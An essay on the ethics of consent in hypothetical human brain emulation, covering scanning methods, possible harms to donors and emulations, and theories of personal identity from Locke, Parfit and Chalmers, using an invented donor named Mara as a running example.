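# Self-regarding risk and risk to a new person in human brain emulation

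## Brain emulation, the donor and the risks

Whole brain emulation, also known as mind uploading, is a proposed technology for copying how a particular brain works into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model on hardware powerful enough for it to do what the brain did. The donor is the living human whose brain is scanned, and the emulation is the mind that results from running the model.

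Nobody has emulated a human brain, and it may be impossible, but philosophers have written about the ethics of it, including the problem of consent. Adults may accept dangers for themselves that they may not force on other people. Someone who climbs without a rope runs a self-regarding risk, meaning that the harms would fall on the climber. Someone who drives drunk also runs an imposed risk, because the harms could fall on others. A donor who agrees to a brain scan is like the climber only if the mind that later wakes in the computer is her own. If it is a new person, that person would bear the harms of anything that goes wrong without having consented to the risk.

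### How an emulation would be made

The usual description of human brain emulation comes from the philosopher Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He says the model must be so faithful that it has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain" (quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*).

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between an emulation and a good imitation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would have the memory itself, in the copied wiring, or would report that it had none.

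Researchers would first record activity in the donor's brain while she is alive, because the wiring alone does not show how strongly one neuron drives another. To map the wiring, technicians would then fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software would trace the nerve fibres from slice to slice, and people would check the tracing for mistakes, such as a trace that stops partway along a fibre.

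Modellers next turn the map into equations. In the simplest version, each neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, fires, and starts again. More detailed versions model the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Finding the numbers for these equations is the hard part. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not the strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers guess these values, take them from earlier studies, or tune them until the model behaves as it should. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron of a whole mammalian brain will stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, which means much of a human emulation would have to be inferred from anatomy.

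Finally, the model has to run. A brain relies on signals from its body and surroundings, so engineers would have to supply a simulated or robotic body and an environment for it, as well as hardware.

### Destructive scans, non-destructive scans and gradual replacement

Slicing a brain to scan it would end a living donor's biological life, and with present methods only destructive scans can resolve individual synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the mapping as inherently destructive and as work on the dead. A donor could also consent years ahead to a scan after a natural death, so the scan would not shorten her life.

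A non-destructive scan would let the donor go on with her life while the emulation runs, but no existing instrument can perform one detailed enough for emulation. Functional MRI and EEG can follow activity across the whole brain of a living person, but they cannot resolve single neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes work at Stanford to build a predictive model of the human brain from this type of non-invasive recording, but a model of how large networks behave falls far short of a copy of one participant's mind.

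Gradual replacement is a third route, and so far only a thought experiment. Surgeons would replace the donor's neurons a few at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, until nothing biological remained. There would be no moment when one mind stopped and another started elsewhere. In principle, the donor could stay awake and stop the procedure partway, which nobody can do during a destructive scan.

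As of late 2026, the field is far from emulating a human brain. The largest running model that follows a measured wiring diagram appears to be the one in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), with 172,433 simulated neurons wired like the brain and nerve cord of a female fruit fly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The fly model would not count as an emulation under the minimum criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues, because it uses simple integrate-and-fire units and the criteria require neurons with several compartments and connections that grow and change. Mineault says that no one has uploaded even a fly. Supercomputers have run networks approaching human size, but these were feasibility tests that simplified the biology and did not reproduce any person's actual wiring.

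### The assumption that the emulation is conscious

Consent to the emulation's suffering matters only if the emulation can suffer, so the rest of the argument assumes that it is conscious. Defenders of that assumption use an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers. If replacing neurons with equivalent chips changed a person's experience, engineers could switch a small group of parts back and forth and make her colours flip between red and green without her noticing, which is hard to believe. According to Chomanski, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum objects that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on how it converts information between electrical and chemical form, in which case a copy at the level of whole neurons would miss it.

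Sandberg leaves this open and proposes assuming that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treating it accordingly. He calls this a principle of analogy and applies it first to animals. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. This is a cautious rule for people who run emulations, but for a donor deciding whether to have a destructive scan, the cautious assumption is that nobody will wake up.

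### Who would bear the harms, and when

Chomanski credits Sandberg with pioneering the subject. Sandberg's paper is a survey that ranges from virtual laboratory animals to legal puzzles that copying would create, such as whether a contract binds every copy of the person who signed it and how to divide votes when a voter can duplicate herself. He also considers emulations that volunteer for lethal experiments while a backup is stored. A smaller group of harms bears on a donor's consent, and these are discussed below in the order in which they would happen.

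The first risk, to the donor, comes from the scan. Making a human emulation would most likely destroy the original brain, and Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, in its account of Sandberg's views, compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. Even a supposedly non-destructive scan could injure the donor. On any theory of what a person is, whatever happens to the donor's body happens to her, but how much she loses depends on the theory. If the scan destroys her brain, she has died unless the emulation is her, in which case she has lost her body but gone on living.

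Suppose next that the scan succeeds but the emulation is not conscious. It talks and answers to the donor's name but experiences nothing. This outcome cannot hurt the emulation, but it harms the donor, who gave up her biological life for a continuation that never came, and perhaps her family, who may never find out. Live Science quotes Sandberg's view that there is "no easy way to prove" whether software can suffer. The assumption of consciousness sets this harm aside, but a real donor could not ignore it.

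Scan errors bring a different kind of harm, which starts when the emulation wakes and is borne by the emulation itself. Sandberg expects that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, towards whom their makers would have a duty of care. The damage could be mild or very severe. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he warned in a 2013 talk of emulations that have lives "not worth experiencing" or cannot express their wishes. An emulation in both situations would be worse off still, since it could not ask anyone to stop.

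A flawless emulation might still be miserable because of its surroundings. A crude simulated body, an empty or monotonous environment, or a running speed that puts it out of step with everyone it knows would distress a healthy human mind, and so would distress a faithful copy of one. Sandberg also covered this in his talk, and raised the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time. Better scanning would not help, and whoever builds the surroundings would have to fix the problem, which makes this harm easier to prevent and easier to blame on someone.

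The remaining harms could come years later, through the way other people treat the emulation. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's observation that an emulation's software and mental states could be "erased or changed by anybody with access to the system", and that an emulation could be illicitly copied without detecting it. Chomanski calls this vulnerability and borrows a definition from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis: one party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Small children grow out of this position, but an emulation with an adult mind might stay in it for its whole existence.

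Chomanski thinks it unobjectionable that airline passengers depend on the crew for their lives, partly because they chose to. He argues that an emulation cannot have chosen its dependence, since it could not accept or refuse anything before it was created. But this assumes that the emulation did not exist before someone switched it on. If the emulation is the donor, it existed for decades beforehand and signed a form. Chomanski's objection about missing consent is therefore strong only if the emulation is a new person. He can leave that question open because he is asking what institutions would protect emulations from abuse, but a donor needs to answer it to know what she may consent to.

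### Likeness and identity

Philosophers use "numerical identity" to mean being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two copies of a novel from the same print run match word for word, but they are two books, and coffee spilled on one leaves the other dry. A thing can also change a great deal and keep its numerical identity. A woman of fifty barely resembles the girl in her old school photograph, yet they are one person, so if the girl broke her arm, the woman once broke her arm.

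An emulation made from an accurate scan might remember everything the donor remembers, make her jokes and recognise her children, but this would not settle whether it was the donor or a second person exactly like her. A higher-resolution scan would not settle it, because a perfect copy of a book is still a copy. Asking the emulation would not settle it either, because in both cases it would remember the donor's life as its own and sincerely give her name.

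### Mara

Mara is a hypothetical donor, and the numbers in her case are invented because nobody knows the real odds. She is a competent adult under no pressure, and the scanning team has told her everything it knows about the risks. She consents to a destructive scan on Monday, and an emulation wakes on Tuesday.

Of 100 such emulations, each from a different donor, 90 are healthy, eight have impairments from scan errors, and two wake in severe distress, also caused by scan errors. The distress lasts a month as they experience it. Software can run faster or slower than a brain, and at ten times normal speed that month would take three days of real time. The figures leave out bad surroundings and later mistreatment, which depend on what people do after Tuesday.

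A patient could accept an operation on these terms. If she were one of the unlucky two, her doctors would owe her care, but she could hardly complain that they had exposed her to the risk without asking.

Suppose the emulation that wakes on Tuesday is one of the two. It remembers Monday, including the conversation about the odds and agreeing to them. If it is Mara, she accepted a risk to herself and is going through a month that she knew might come. If it is somebody else, Mara's life ended in the scan, and the risk she accepted fell on a new person, less than a day old, who is now suffering.

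## How consent permits a risk to oneself, and the argument that it covers an emulation

When a competent patient consents to an operation, a cut that would otherwise be assault becomes ordinary medicine. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, a chapter on medical ethics, explain this as a waiver. Before he consents, the patient has a claim against the surgeon, a right that she not cut him, and she has a duty to respect it. By consenting, he gives up that claim and releases her from the duty. The waiver covers only this surgeon and this operation, so everyone else in the hospital must still leave him alone.

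Only the person who holds a claim can give it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as having a fixed structure, in which one person agrees to what another will do to her. A competent man's wife cannot consent to an operation on him, even if she knows exactly what he would say, and neither can his identical twin. He would keep his claim, so a surgeon who relied on their agreement would still wrong him. Guardians do decide for patients who cannot decide for themselves, but they must act in the patient's interests and so have less freedom than a patient choosing for himself.

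When Mara signs on Monday, she gives up claims of her own against the scanning team. If the mind that wakes on Tuesday is somebody else, that person has her own claims, which Mara could not give up because she never held them.

### What makes consent valid

DeGrazia and Millum set five conditions for valid consent. The person must be capable of making the decision, be told what whoever asks for his consent knows, understand what he is agreeing to, agree freely, and express his agreement in a way both parties recognise.

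A donor can make a choice that is unwise, or that her friends think mad, and still be competent, as long as she can weigh the scan against the things she values.

The disclosure that consent requires is mostly a matter of honesty. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a man with a sore neck who lets a friend twist it. The friend doesn't know the danger and twists too far. The man was foolish, but he consented. If an osteopath who knows the danger gives him the same twist without warning him, his consent is invalid, although he understands no less than he did with his friend. So the first donors could validly consent to a scan whose odds nobody knows, provided the team admitted that it didn't know them. The team would also have to tell donors that philosophers disagree about whether a donor survives as her emulation, since few facts could matter more to the decision.

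However honestly a donor is informed, she cannot know in advance what it is like to wake up as software. Philosophers call an experience transformative if it changes what a person knows or values so much that she cannot judge it beforehand. Some philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think a person can still consent to such an experience if she realises how little she understands and goes ahead anyway.

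Threats and deception make consent involuntary, but desperate circumstances need not. A dying woman may feel that she has no choice but to be scanned. A patient whose only hope is a drug with severe side effects is in the same position, and few people think doctors should withhold the drug because his illness left him no other option.

Consent also covers only what a person has agreed to. DeGrazia and Millum describe a researcher who collects blood samples for work on diabetes and, ten years later, wants to use them to study heart disease and mood disorders. If the patients agreed only to diabetes research, she should ask for their consent again when possible. Likewise, a donor who accepts the risk of scan errors has not agreed to let a technician secretly run copies of her.

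A donor can meet all these conditions and still be wrong about what will happen to her. Cancer patients who join the earliest trials of a drug often overestimate their chances, and DeGrazia and Millum count their consent as valid if the researchers gave them a fair opportunity to understand the facts. So if Mara expects to wake up in the computer and does not, her consent to the scan may still be valid, but it would cover only what the team did to her.

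### Mill, Feinberg and the willing person

The best-known defence of taking risks with oneself is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Society, he argued, may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. "Over himself, over his own body and mind," he wrote, "the individual is sovereign." He extended this protection to conduct that affects others, if they take part with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". He did not extend it to children, who need protection from their own actions.

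Mill knew that almost everything a person does affects someone else, so he counted only direct effects. Mara's husband will grieve if she dies in the scan, but his loss is indirect because it comes through what happened to her. If the emulation is a new person and wakes in distress, it is harmed directly, so by Mill's test the scan would concern another person as plainly as hitting someone would.

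The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, developed Mill's position into a theory of what the criminal law may forbid. He relied on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which he rendered as "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents". The Latin *injuria* means a wrong. The maxim would be false if it meant an injury, because a boxer who agrees to a fight can still have his jaw broken.

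Feinberg therefore separated two senses of harm. In the first, something sets back a person's interests, such as her health or income. In the second, somebody violates her rights. The injury to the boxer's jaw is a harm in the first sense only, which Feinberg calls a non-wrongful harm. He thought the state may use criminal law to prevent a harm only if it is a harm in both senses. He used the term "legal paternalism" for the opposing view that the state may also ban conduct to protect the person who chooses it.

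Under Feinberg's distinction, consent does little for the emulation that wakes in distress, because its month is equally bad whether or not it is Mara. If it is Mara, she has suffered a non-wrongful harm. If it is not Mara, the maxim does not excuse the team, because the person who suffered is not the one who consented.

### The argument in four premises

To show that a donor's consent covers the emulation, one has to establish four things:

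1. A competent adult may waive her claims against risks to herself.
2. The emulation is the donor.
3. The donor's waiver extends to the harms that the emulation may suffer.
4. No other moral reason forbids making the emulation.

If all four are true, making the emulation wrongs nobody.

One of premises 2 and 3 can be true without the other. The team told Mara about scan errors, so if the distressed emulation is Mara, she accepted the risk of its month of distress. Suppose instead that the emulation wakes in perfect health and a year later the company hosting it cuts off its sight and hearing to save money. Even if it is Mara, she never agreed to that, just as a patient who consents to an appendectomy has not agreed to be robbed in the recovery room. The argument is strongest for scan errors, which a team could in time learn to estimate and disclose. It is much weaker for the erasure, editing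 and copying that Sandberg worries about, since they depend on what strangers decide years later. A donor might try to cover them by consenting in advance to anything anyone does to the emulation, but bioethicists generally disapprove of such open-ended consent.

The argument needs premise 4 because consent removes only the consenter's own objections. DeGrazia and Millum likewise write that consent renders an act permissible "provided no other ethical constraints apply".

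### Rothblatt's mindclones

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt gave a version of this argument in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, a 2011 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She writes about mindclones, which are conscious software copies of particular people. Software she calls mindware would build a mindclone from a mindfile, a digital record of the person's memories, opinions and habits. The process would not require slicing a brain, and the original person would go on living alongside the copy.

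Rothblatt asks how anyone can ethically create a mindclone that never consented to the experiment. One of her answers is that it did consent, because the mindclone and its biological original are the same person and the original asked for it. She compares this with plastic surgery, where she says nobody has an ethical objection if a person authorises "one, two or twenty-two" operations on her face, even if she comes out almost unrecognisable. Rothblatt thinks the choice to go from one instantiation to two is also the person's own.

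She applies this to suffering too. If a new mindclone feels pain or fear, she writes, the feeling belongs to "an existing soul who now transcends two substrates, brain and software". She compares its awakening to a painful education. Her example is that she cried when she first read about Nazi atrocities against pregnant women, and the reading changed her. But she had known what she was getting into, and the mind she was changing was her own.

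Rothblatt supports the claim that a person and their mindclone are one person by quoting the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who describes the self as a collage of habits, jokes and phrases picked up from other people. She reasons that if we are made of pieces of others, a mindclone made from us must be far more thoroughly us.

This argument proves too much, because on Hofstadter's picture a wife of forty years carries a good deal of her husband in her mind, yet he cannot consent to an operation on her. The comparison with surgery is also incomplete. A patient who chooses a facelift feels the bruises herself, whereas a woman who ordered a mindclone could sleep soundly at home while it panicked, and would hear about its fear as she hears about anyone else's. Rothblatt would answer that part of the woman was panicking somewhere else. Rothblatt may be right, but the facelift comparison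 gives no reason to believe it. The case for being the same person as the donor is stronger for an emulation than for a mindclone, because a scan would capture memories that were never recorded.

Rothblatt would let people do as they please with their bodies and minds as long as no doctor has to harm them "without a countervailing benefit". This is stricter than DeGrazia and Millum's account, which lets a volunteer join an experiment that will not benefit her. Mara's benefit would be further life in software, which is a large benefit for a woman with a month to live. A healthy woman of thirty would be giving up perhaps fifty years of biological life for it, and her surgeon might well refuse.

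Rothblatt does not use the argument for bemans, her word for software minds that are not copies of anyone. A beman's consciousness would be new, so its maker could claim at most something like the right to have children, and researchers would have to wake it in small stages while an ethics board watched for suffering. Her easier route for mindclones therefore depends entirely on a mindclone being the same person as its original. She also allows a guardian or review committee to consent for any mind that cannot, including a mindclone.

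### Cerullo on preservation as a medical choice

Michael Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, uses ordinary medical ethics to defend a similar permission. In the procedure he considers, technicians would pump fixatives through the blood vessels of a patient's brain soon after her death, then embed the brain in plastic resin. Decades or centuries later, engineers would scan it and run the emulation. Cerullo holds that memory and personality lie in the connections between neurons, so a person is not irreversibly dead while the pattern of those connections survives. On this view, preservation is a life-saving procedure that a patient has the same right to choose or refuse as any other, and only serious harm to society could justify banning it.

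He looks for such harm and finds none. He considers whether the rich would monopolise the technology, whether an ageless population would use up resources, whether families would pressure dying relatives into it, and whether the young would lose their chance. He replies to the first worry that preserving a brain should cost about as much as a minor medical procedure, and that emulation should get cheaper, as gene sequencing did. He replies to the second that many rich countries face population decline.

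Cerullo's list does not include harm to the emulation. He can leave it out because he assumes that the patient is convinced she will continue as the emulation. He sets aside the philosophical question of whether she is right, though he says there are good arguments on her side. Yet he also writes that such a patient "correctly views" preservation as life-saving. Her conviction can make her request sincere, and it may be enough for valid consent to what happens to her own brain, but it cannot make preservation life-saving. If the emulation is a new person, it belongs to the society that Cerullo wants to protect and is more exposed to harm than anyone else in it.

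He also argues that a preserved patient whom nobody revives is no worse off than if she had refused. This is a good reason for a dying person to accept the procedure, but it does not apply to a revival that goes wrong.

### Harms that may be too severe for consent

Premise 1, that an adult may waive her claims against risks to herself, is easy to accept for boxing and surgery. It is harder to accept when she seems to sign away everything. Simmons (1998) points out in *Consent* that most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you. The right to leave a medical trial may also be one that nobody can give up. Even Mill would not enforce a slavery contract, because he thought a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his freedom.

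A bad outcome for an emulation could look more like these cases than like a botched operation. A surgical patient in agony can have an anaesthetic, and in the worst case he dies. A damaged emulation might depend completely on whoever owns the computer, with no means of leaving and no body that would eventually die.

One explanation for the limit, which Simmons mentions, is that some rights are inalienable, meaning that the holder cannot give them up. If a right against endless suffering is one of these, premise 1 is false for that harm. Peter Schaber offers a different explanation in *The Volenti Maxim* (2020). He distinguishes duties that are sensitive to consent from duties that are not, and argues that valid consent releases other people only from the first kind. Anyone who breaches a duty of the second kind wrongs the consenter even though she consented. On his account, Mara's waiver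 could be valid and the team could still wrong her by making an emulation that it knew would suffer without relief. The mistake would then lie in premise 4, that no other moral reason forbids the act. *Consent to Harm* (2009) discusses a further possibility, that nobody can consent to violations of dignity. A company that rewrote an emulation's personality to amuse its customers might violate the emulation's dignity without causing any pain.

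Exploitation also counts against premise 4. DeGrazia and Millum describe a malaria trial whose organisers cut the payment to volunteers because local people are desperate for work. The volunteers agree and may benefit, but the researchers still take unfair advantage of them. A firm that offered to emulate dying people who were too poor to pay, in return for decades of unpaid labour, would face the same objection.

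Liberals such as Feinberg reply that self-rule means little without a right "to decide foolishly, to take big risks". They think hard paternalism, which overrides a competent adult's informed and voluntary choice for her own good, treats her as a child. Richard Arneson defends hard paternalism against Feinberg in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. But liberals can explain much of the unease about slavery without hard paternalism. Feinberg wanted stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the possible harm was graver and harder to reverse. When a man asks to become a slave, a court has strong reason to suspect that he is confused, desperate or under threat, and it can turn him away without claiming to know his interests better than he does. He can also still serve if the court refuses to enforce the contract, and he can stop when he wants to.

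For emulation, this suggests guaranteeing that the emulation can always have itself paused or switched off. Its situation would then resemble slavery much less, and Mara's own gamble would seem to be within her rights.

The liberal reply is less convincing where the emulation may be too damaged to ask for a pause and nobody is monitoring it. A donor could fully understand this danger and sign without any pressure, so doubts about her state of mind cannot explain our reluctance to let the team proceed. A liberal must either accept that the team may proceed or admit that consent cannot permit some suffering. Liberals could admit this without giving up much, because a rule against running an unmonitored emulation that might be in agony would protect the emulation whether or not it was the donor, and would leave donors free to take milder risks.

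Destructive scans of living donors reach a limit on consent much sooner. If the emulation is Mara, nobody died, but if it is not, the team killed her on Monday, and most legal systems refuse to enforce a person's agreement to be killed. Donors who arrange to be scanned after their natural death avoid this problem.

### Which premise each view of identity affects

Premise 2, that the emulation is the donor, is true on some theories of personal identity and false on others. On the psychological view, a person persists through overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. An accurate scan would preserve these, so the premise is true as long as there is only one emulation and the donor does not survive beside it. With two successors the premise is hard to defend, because two separate beings cannot both be numerically identical with one donor. On the biological view, a person is a living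 organism, or at least needs the same living brain to persist, so the premise is false however accurate the scan. On the further-fact view, identity is something beyond all physical and psychological continuity, so the premise may be true or false, and we could not test which.

Some philosophers think that a person's self-interested concern for a future being need not depend on numerical identity. They can do without premise 2 if the donor stands in the right relation to the emulation, but they then have to defend premise 3, about how far the waiver extends, by showing that a waiver covers a being related to the donor in that way. Premise 3 is also harder to defend when an emulation is so damaged that it shares few memories or intentions with the donor.

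The no-self view holds that no lasting subject lies beneath the passing states of a mind and body. This casts doubt on premise 1 as well as premise 2, because the idea of accepting a risk to oneself assumes that the person who signs on Monday still exists to bear the harm on Tuesday.

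## Is the emulation the donor? Psychological, biological and further-fact views

Premise 2 of the consent argument, that the emulation is the donor, is most plausible in the simplest case. The scan destroys Mara's brain on Monday, and on Tuesday one healthy emulation wakes up remembering her life. Mara has not survived alongside it, and there is no second emulation. Philosophers who accept all these facts still disagree about whether the emulation is Mara.

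### Memory, connectedness and continuity

The psychological view goes back to John Locke, who argued in 1694 that a person extends as far back as her consciousness of past thoughts and actions. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body with the prince's memories, and he thought everyone would agree that the result would be the same person as the prince. If a person can move to another body along with her memories, perhaps she can also move to a computer.

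In 1785 Thomas Reid found a flaw in the simplest version of this idea, that a person is whoever she can remember being. A boy is flogged at school, captures an enemy flag as an officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, but the general remembers only capturing the flag. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

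The philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this problem by separating two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. It comes in degrees, so the general has many links to himself last week and few to the boy. Parfit conceded that nobody could say precisely how many links are enough, but he suggested that connectedness is strong if there are at least half as many links over a day as there are over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy because he was strongly connected each day to himself the day before.

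Continuity has no degrees. Parfit (1973) compared it to being someone's relative, and compared connectedness to being a close relative. A third cousin is as much a relative as a sister is, but the sister is closer.

An accurate emulation would easily pass Parfit's test. On Tuesday it would have nearly all the memories, plans and traits that Mara would have had after an ordinary night's sleep. It would share far more of these with Mara on Monday than she shared with herself at twenty.

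### Quasi-memory

Anyone who defines a person by her memories must decide which memories count. A man who believes he is Napoleon may seem to remember the battle of Austerlitz, but he does not really remember it, because he was not there. Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that memory presupposes personal identity and so cannot explain it. We must know who was at the battle before we can tell who remembers it. Likewise, the emulation seems to remember signing a consent form, but it really remembers doing so only if it is Mara.

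In 1970 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered this objection with the idea of quasi-memory. A person quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, someone had it, and it caused her apparent memory in the right way. The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* define quasi-memory more briefly as a memory of something that may or may not be one's own past experience. An ordinary memory is then a quasi-memory of one's own experience.

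In Parfit's example, Jane lets surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She seems to remember looking across the water in Venice at a white church, though only Paul has been there. She quasi-remembers Paul's view of the church without being Paul. A man who thinks he is Napoleon does not quasi-remember Napoleon's life, because Napoleon's experiences did not cause his delusion in the right way.

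Even a philosopher who thinks Mara is dead can agree that the emulation quasi-remembers signing the form. A defender of the psychological view can therefore appeal to the emulation's quasi-memories, and to similar relations such as quasi-intention, without first assuming whose they are.

The lecture notes *PHI 350 Parfit* name Marya Schechtman as a critic who questions whether quasi-memory avoids assuming a continuing person. A woman's memory of her wedding makes sense alongside her other memories of her husband and the guests, and a stranger who received it alone would be bewildered. This may be a problem for Jane, but much less so for an emulation, which would receive all of Mara's memories together.

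### The right kind of cause

If a novelist happened to invent a character whose memories matched Mara's exactly, nobody would think that Mara had survived in the novel. For her to survive, her own mental life must cause the later one. Parfit distinguished three versions of the psychological view by how strict this requirement is. On the narrow version, the psychological links must have their normal cause, which for memory is the continued existence of the same brain. On the wide version any reliable cause will do, and on the widest any cause at all.

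The best-known test of these versions is Parfit's Teletransporter, in *The Unimportance of Identity*. The machine destroys a traveller's body on Earth while recording the exact state of every cell. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy of the body out of new matter. The person who wakes up there seems to remember pressing the button. Some people think the traveller has reached Mars, and others think he has died. He survives on the wide and widest versions, but not on the narrow one.

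Parfit thought it made no difference whether the cause was normal or reliable. He compared an unreliable cause to a treatment that usually fails but sometimes cures a disease completely. A patient it cures is as healthy as anyone else, whatever the odds were. The comparison is persuasive about the value of the result, but it does not show that the person on Mars is the traveller. The patient exists throughout the treatment, and it is disputed whether the traveller exists throughout the journey.

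A destructive scan resembles teletransportation, except that the engineers rebuild the brain's functions in a computer instead of copying the body's cells. The wide version would treat the two alike if the emulation is conscious and the scan is reliable. But if modellers fill gaps in the scan with values from earlier studies, other people's brains have shaped part of the emulation, and any match with Mara is partly luck. Even the wide version would clearly support premise 2 only if such guesses were few and minor.

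### Chalmers's argument from a scan that spares the donor

An argument that an emulation would be conscious does not show that it would be the donor. Chalmers (2014, reprinted from a 2010 paper) makes this point in *Mind Uploading* with the example of an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of conscious experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

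He then gives two arguments that reach opposite conclusions about destructive scans. The pessimistic one begins with a man called Dave, whose scan does him no harm. Dave's body walks out of the clinic and an emulation wakes up in the computer. Most people would say that the man with the body is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's house and friends. The argument runs:

1. After a non-destructive scan, the emulation is not Dave.
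2. If the emulation is not Dave after a non-destructive scan, it is not Dave after a destructive scan.
3. So after a destructive scan, the emulation is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because the emulation is the same in both cases. The only difference is what happens to a body somewhere else.

One way to reject the second premise is the closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, within certain limits. The closest continuer is Dave's body if it survives and the emulation if it does not. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on outside facts. The theory also has an odd effect on consent, because a team could not tell a distressed emulation whether it had agreed to the risk without checking whether the original brain had been destroyed.

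Rejecting the first premise is harder. If the emulation and the man with the body are both Dave, they must be the same person, even though they may be doing and feeling different things. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is that Dave survives as both without being identical to either. On this view, Dave could also survive a destructive scan, but survival would not always require identity.

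### Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement

For the optimistic argument, suppose that surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. After 100 months no neurons are left.

1. Each month, the person who leaves the clinic is the person who came in.
2. If that is true of every month, Dave after 100 months is the Dave who began.
3. So Dave survives the complete replacement of his brain.

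Someone who rejects the first premise must think that Dave dies in one of the months. Chalmers then shrinks the steps until each replaces a single neuron. If losing one neuron could end Dave's life, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without anyone noticing. A critic could say instead that Dave gradually fades away, but the body also replaces the matter in a healthy brain over the years, so we might all be fading away too.

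Chalmers adds an argument from consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout, and no single replacement interrupts his experience, his stream of consciousness seems unbroken from the first month to the last, so he seems to remain the same person.

He next speeds up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, everything is replaced at once, which looks very much like a destructive scan, so by this argument Dave would survive a destructive scan too.

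Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, objects that surviving an early step does not guarantee surviving a late one. He thinks he could survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but could not survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits differ from Lego because they perform the functions of the neurons they replace. But the claim that this keeps Dave alive assumes that a person goes wherever the functions of his brain go, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

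Weir also takes up two objections from Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. Chalmers expects that friends and relatives would accept someone whose brain had been gradually replaced, but the first objection is that they would accept an undetectable impostor just as readily. The second is that consciousness could continue without a gap but not belong to the same person throughout, so Dave's might have given way to somebody else's.

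These objections narrow Chalmers's conclusion but leave it useful. Someone who already thinks that function preserves identity has no reason to stop believing it once 40 or 90 per cent of the brain has been replaced, but the argument gives doubters little reason to change their minds.

Chalmers is undecided. He notes that the two arguments cannot both be sound. He says his instincts favour the optimist, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He would happily accept gradual replacement. In his view, the pessimist's best defence is that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement carry a person's identity from the old brain to the new one. A ship whose owner replaces one plank at a time seems to remain the same ship, while a replica built from scratch seems to be a new one.

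### Wiley and Koene on speed and distance

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this preference for gradual replacement is a mistake. They imagine that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom, so the result cannot explain a difference in who wakes up. They then connect the two methods through an intermediate case, in which tiny devices settle beside all of a person's neurons, learn how each one behaves, and take over together when a single switch is flipped.

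This instantaneous replacement seems to differ from scan-and-copy only in distance. In scan-and-copy the new brain is across the room, while here each device sits beside the neuron it replaces. But each neuron's function still jumps roughly 10 to 100 microns to its device, and over a whole brain the jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Anyone who thinks that a jump of a few microns is safe but one of a few metres is fatal has to say where the limit lies and why.

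Instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and the gradual method is faster than it sounds. Finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing about a million. Wiley and Koene ask at what rate survival would turn into death. If survival gave way to death gradually as the rate rose, some rates would produce a mind that was 30 per cent the original person and 70 per cent somebody new, and they cannot see what it would mean to create part of a new person.

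They conclude that people survive both methods or neither. They admit that this alone does not show that anyone survives either one, although they think people survive both.

Their argument works well against someone who trusts gradual replacement because it is slow, but less well against someone who trusts it because old and new parts work together. In a choir that replaces one singer a year, new members learn to sing beside old ones. If the choir replaced everyone overnight with perfect mimics, there would be no such overlap. On this second view, the dividing line for a brain falls between replacement in two batches and replacement in one. That line doesn't depend on an arbitrary number of seconds or metres, but it is still uncomfortable, because the two batches could be a millisecond apart.

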